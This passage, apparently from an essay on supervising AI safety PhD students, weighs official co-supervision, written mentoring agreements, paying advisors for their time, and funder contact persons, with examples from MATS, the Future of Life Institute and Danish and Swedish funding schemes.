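The objection about time depends on how many students the professor has. One day a week is about eight hours, which gives each of six students, Oxford's normal maximum for scientists, 80 minutes before any teaching or committee work is subtracted. With two students, it could be several hours each. Either figure is more than Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week, so a student might reasonably choose a busy safety expert over a nominal advisor with plenty of free time.

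The conflict of interest is harder to solve. Suppose a student finds that the professor's company has released a model that behaves dangerously. The student needs advice on whether to publish, and the only expert responsible for them has a large salary at stake. If supervision were split between a mentor at the company and a professor employed only by the university, the student could ask the professor instead. This is an advantage of split supervision, but only if the professor knows enough about the project to give an opinion.

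### Giving the mentor an official role

The most direct fix for an AI safety student is to make the outside mentor an official co-supervisor. The mentor would then have duties towards the student, and would know whom to tell if the student stopped replying. The university would also have to find out who was guiding the research. A seat on the thesis committee is easier to arrange in some US departments, but it solves less of the problem.

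A student gives up some freedom when a mentor takes an official role. An informal mentor who dislikes a new idea can stop helping, but an official one may also be able to hold up the student's progress. A student who has outgrown a mentor's research agenda would have to go through a formal process to replace the mentor. If the mentor works for a company, its lawyers may want a contract about ownership and confidentiality before the company lets the mentor sign anything.

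For these reasons, it seems best to wait until the student and mentor have worked together for a few months. ELLIS's exception for a mentor who has already published with the student follows the same logic. ELLIS fellows can also nominate PhD students they already supervise, so it may not be too late for someone in the middle of a degree.

Few safety organisations seem to offer formal joint supervision. The Future of Humanity Institute combined its own mentors with supervisors from Oxford departments, but it has closed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's current fellowship doesn't list a co-supervisor among its benefits. It's unclear whether two other safety nonprofits, FAR.AI and Timaeus, have such arrangements with universities.

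### Putting the arrangement in writing

A written agreement takes less effort to set up than formal joint supervision and doesn't require the university to approve anyone. One page could record how often the student will meet the advisor and the mentor, who will read drafts, how they will decide authorship, and whether the mentor's employer has to approve publication. This would address the most common gap, in which the advisor and the mentor each assume the other is doing something.

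The page should also cover how the arrangement might end. Jönköping University's *Considerations for legal agreement for doctoral students working with external partners* (2024) suggests the partners decide whether they can pause or end the agreement early, and what happens if the student doesn't complete the doctorate. They should also record any earlier research or patents each side brings to the project. For a safety student, this might be code the mentor wrote before they met.

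A page like this has no legal force, so a mentor who breaks a promise to meet every fortnight faces no penalty. But it lets the student point to a specific broken promise, which is much less awkward than complaining of neglect. It needn't restrict the research if it covers meetings and credit but leaves the topic open. The Danish requirement to get approval for major changes is too strict for exploratory work.

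Some safety programmes already do part of this. MATS promises at least an hour a week with a mentor, but only while the programme lasts. Funders of PhD fellowships could ask for a page of similar commitments covering the whole degree. The Future of Life Institute already contacts the advisor for confirmation, so it would only have to ask a few more questions. This would also make it easy to identify professors who couldn't answer them.

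### Paying for the advisor's time

A professor may neglect a student from outside their field because helping brings them little credit. A funder can change that by paying for supervision. Innovation Fund Denmark gives the university DKK 10,000 a month for three years to cover supervision, courses, facilities and the examination. In France, the École normale supérieure's contracts must state how much time its researchers will spend supervising the student.

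One of the standard funding packages in WASP (2024) assumes supervision of 15%, normally 10% for the main supervisor and 5% for assistants. If this means a share of a 40-hour week, the main supervisor has four hours a week for the student, and the assistants have two between them. Gleave's minimum averages only half an hour a week, though WASP's four hours presumably include reading drafts and doing paperwork.

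Paying for a professor's time doesn't guarantee their interest. The Danish fund holds back 15% of the university's money, or DKK 54,000, until the student gets the degree, and keeps it if the degree takes more than five years. This rewards completion, so the university would still be paid in full if a student with a nominal advisor learned everything from an outside mentor and finished on time. A generous fee might also attract insincere promises of support, as one critic feared the Future of Life Institute's condition would.

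Payment could also reduce the student's freedom. A professor whose budget depends on a project has a reason to keep it going and may resent a student who wants to change advisors. Plantec and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Swedish PhD students by Broström, which found a trade-off between giving a funder the research content it wants and producing academically successful PhDs. A safety funder should therefore pay for hours of advice but not for agreed results.

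Paying a postdoc in the professor's lab for half a day a week might do even more good. In the study of biology students, postdocs' activity predicted the students' progress better than the professor's did. A postdoc could check the code and notice missing baselines, and would usually have more time than the professor.

The best-known safety fellowships don't advertise a payment for the university advisor's time. Funders have given money to professors who already work on safety, such as David Krueger, but their students need formal joint supervision the least.

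### A person to call and a mentor who stays

A funder could also give every student, advisor and mentor one staff member to contact. This would help a mentor whose student has missed three calls, or a student who doesn't want to complain about a professor to the professor's own department. MATS's research managers do something similar during its programme, but a PhD student also needs someone to contact in the years before and after the programme.

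This would take very little work. The Future of Life Institute lists 17 PhD fellows, and even if all of them were still enrolled, half an hour twice a year with each student, advisor and mentor would come to 51 hours a year. Students get the Danish questionnaire only once, halfway through a three-year project, so a student who lost their mentor in the second month could wait 16 months for somebody to ask.

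The contact person shouldn't decide whether to renew the funding, or students will hide their problems. The contact person should also ask about meetings and welfare, not whether the research is promising, because a student who has to defend an unusual idea every six months isn't much freer than one on a professor's grant. Under those conditions, having a contact person barely limits the student's freedom.

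Finally, formal joint supervision gives the student mentoring for the whole degree. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship lasts long enough but doesn't promise mentoring, while the short programmes provide it for only a few months. A student who combines them will probably still have long periods when nobody who knows about AI safety is reading their work.

The UK's Centres for Doctoral Training provide more continuity than most fellowships. They usually fund students for the whole doctorate, and the centre's staff and other students remain if one supervisor leaves. A centre can replace an outside safety mentor only if some of its academics work on safety, which limits this option to certain universities. Students also give up some choice of topic, because each centre has a theme.

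The Danish model of a named co-supervisor is better than promising a student the same mentor for five years, which would be a mistake because the student may need to change topics. Turner thought he should have left impact measures much earlier, and a student tied to a mentor who loved the topic might have found it even harder to leave. A safety nonprofit could promise the student some mentor until the thesis is finished, let the student ask for a different one, and write down who would take over if the first changed jobs. A nonprofit with four researchers might have to share this commitment with another organisation.
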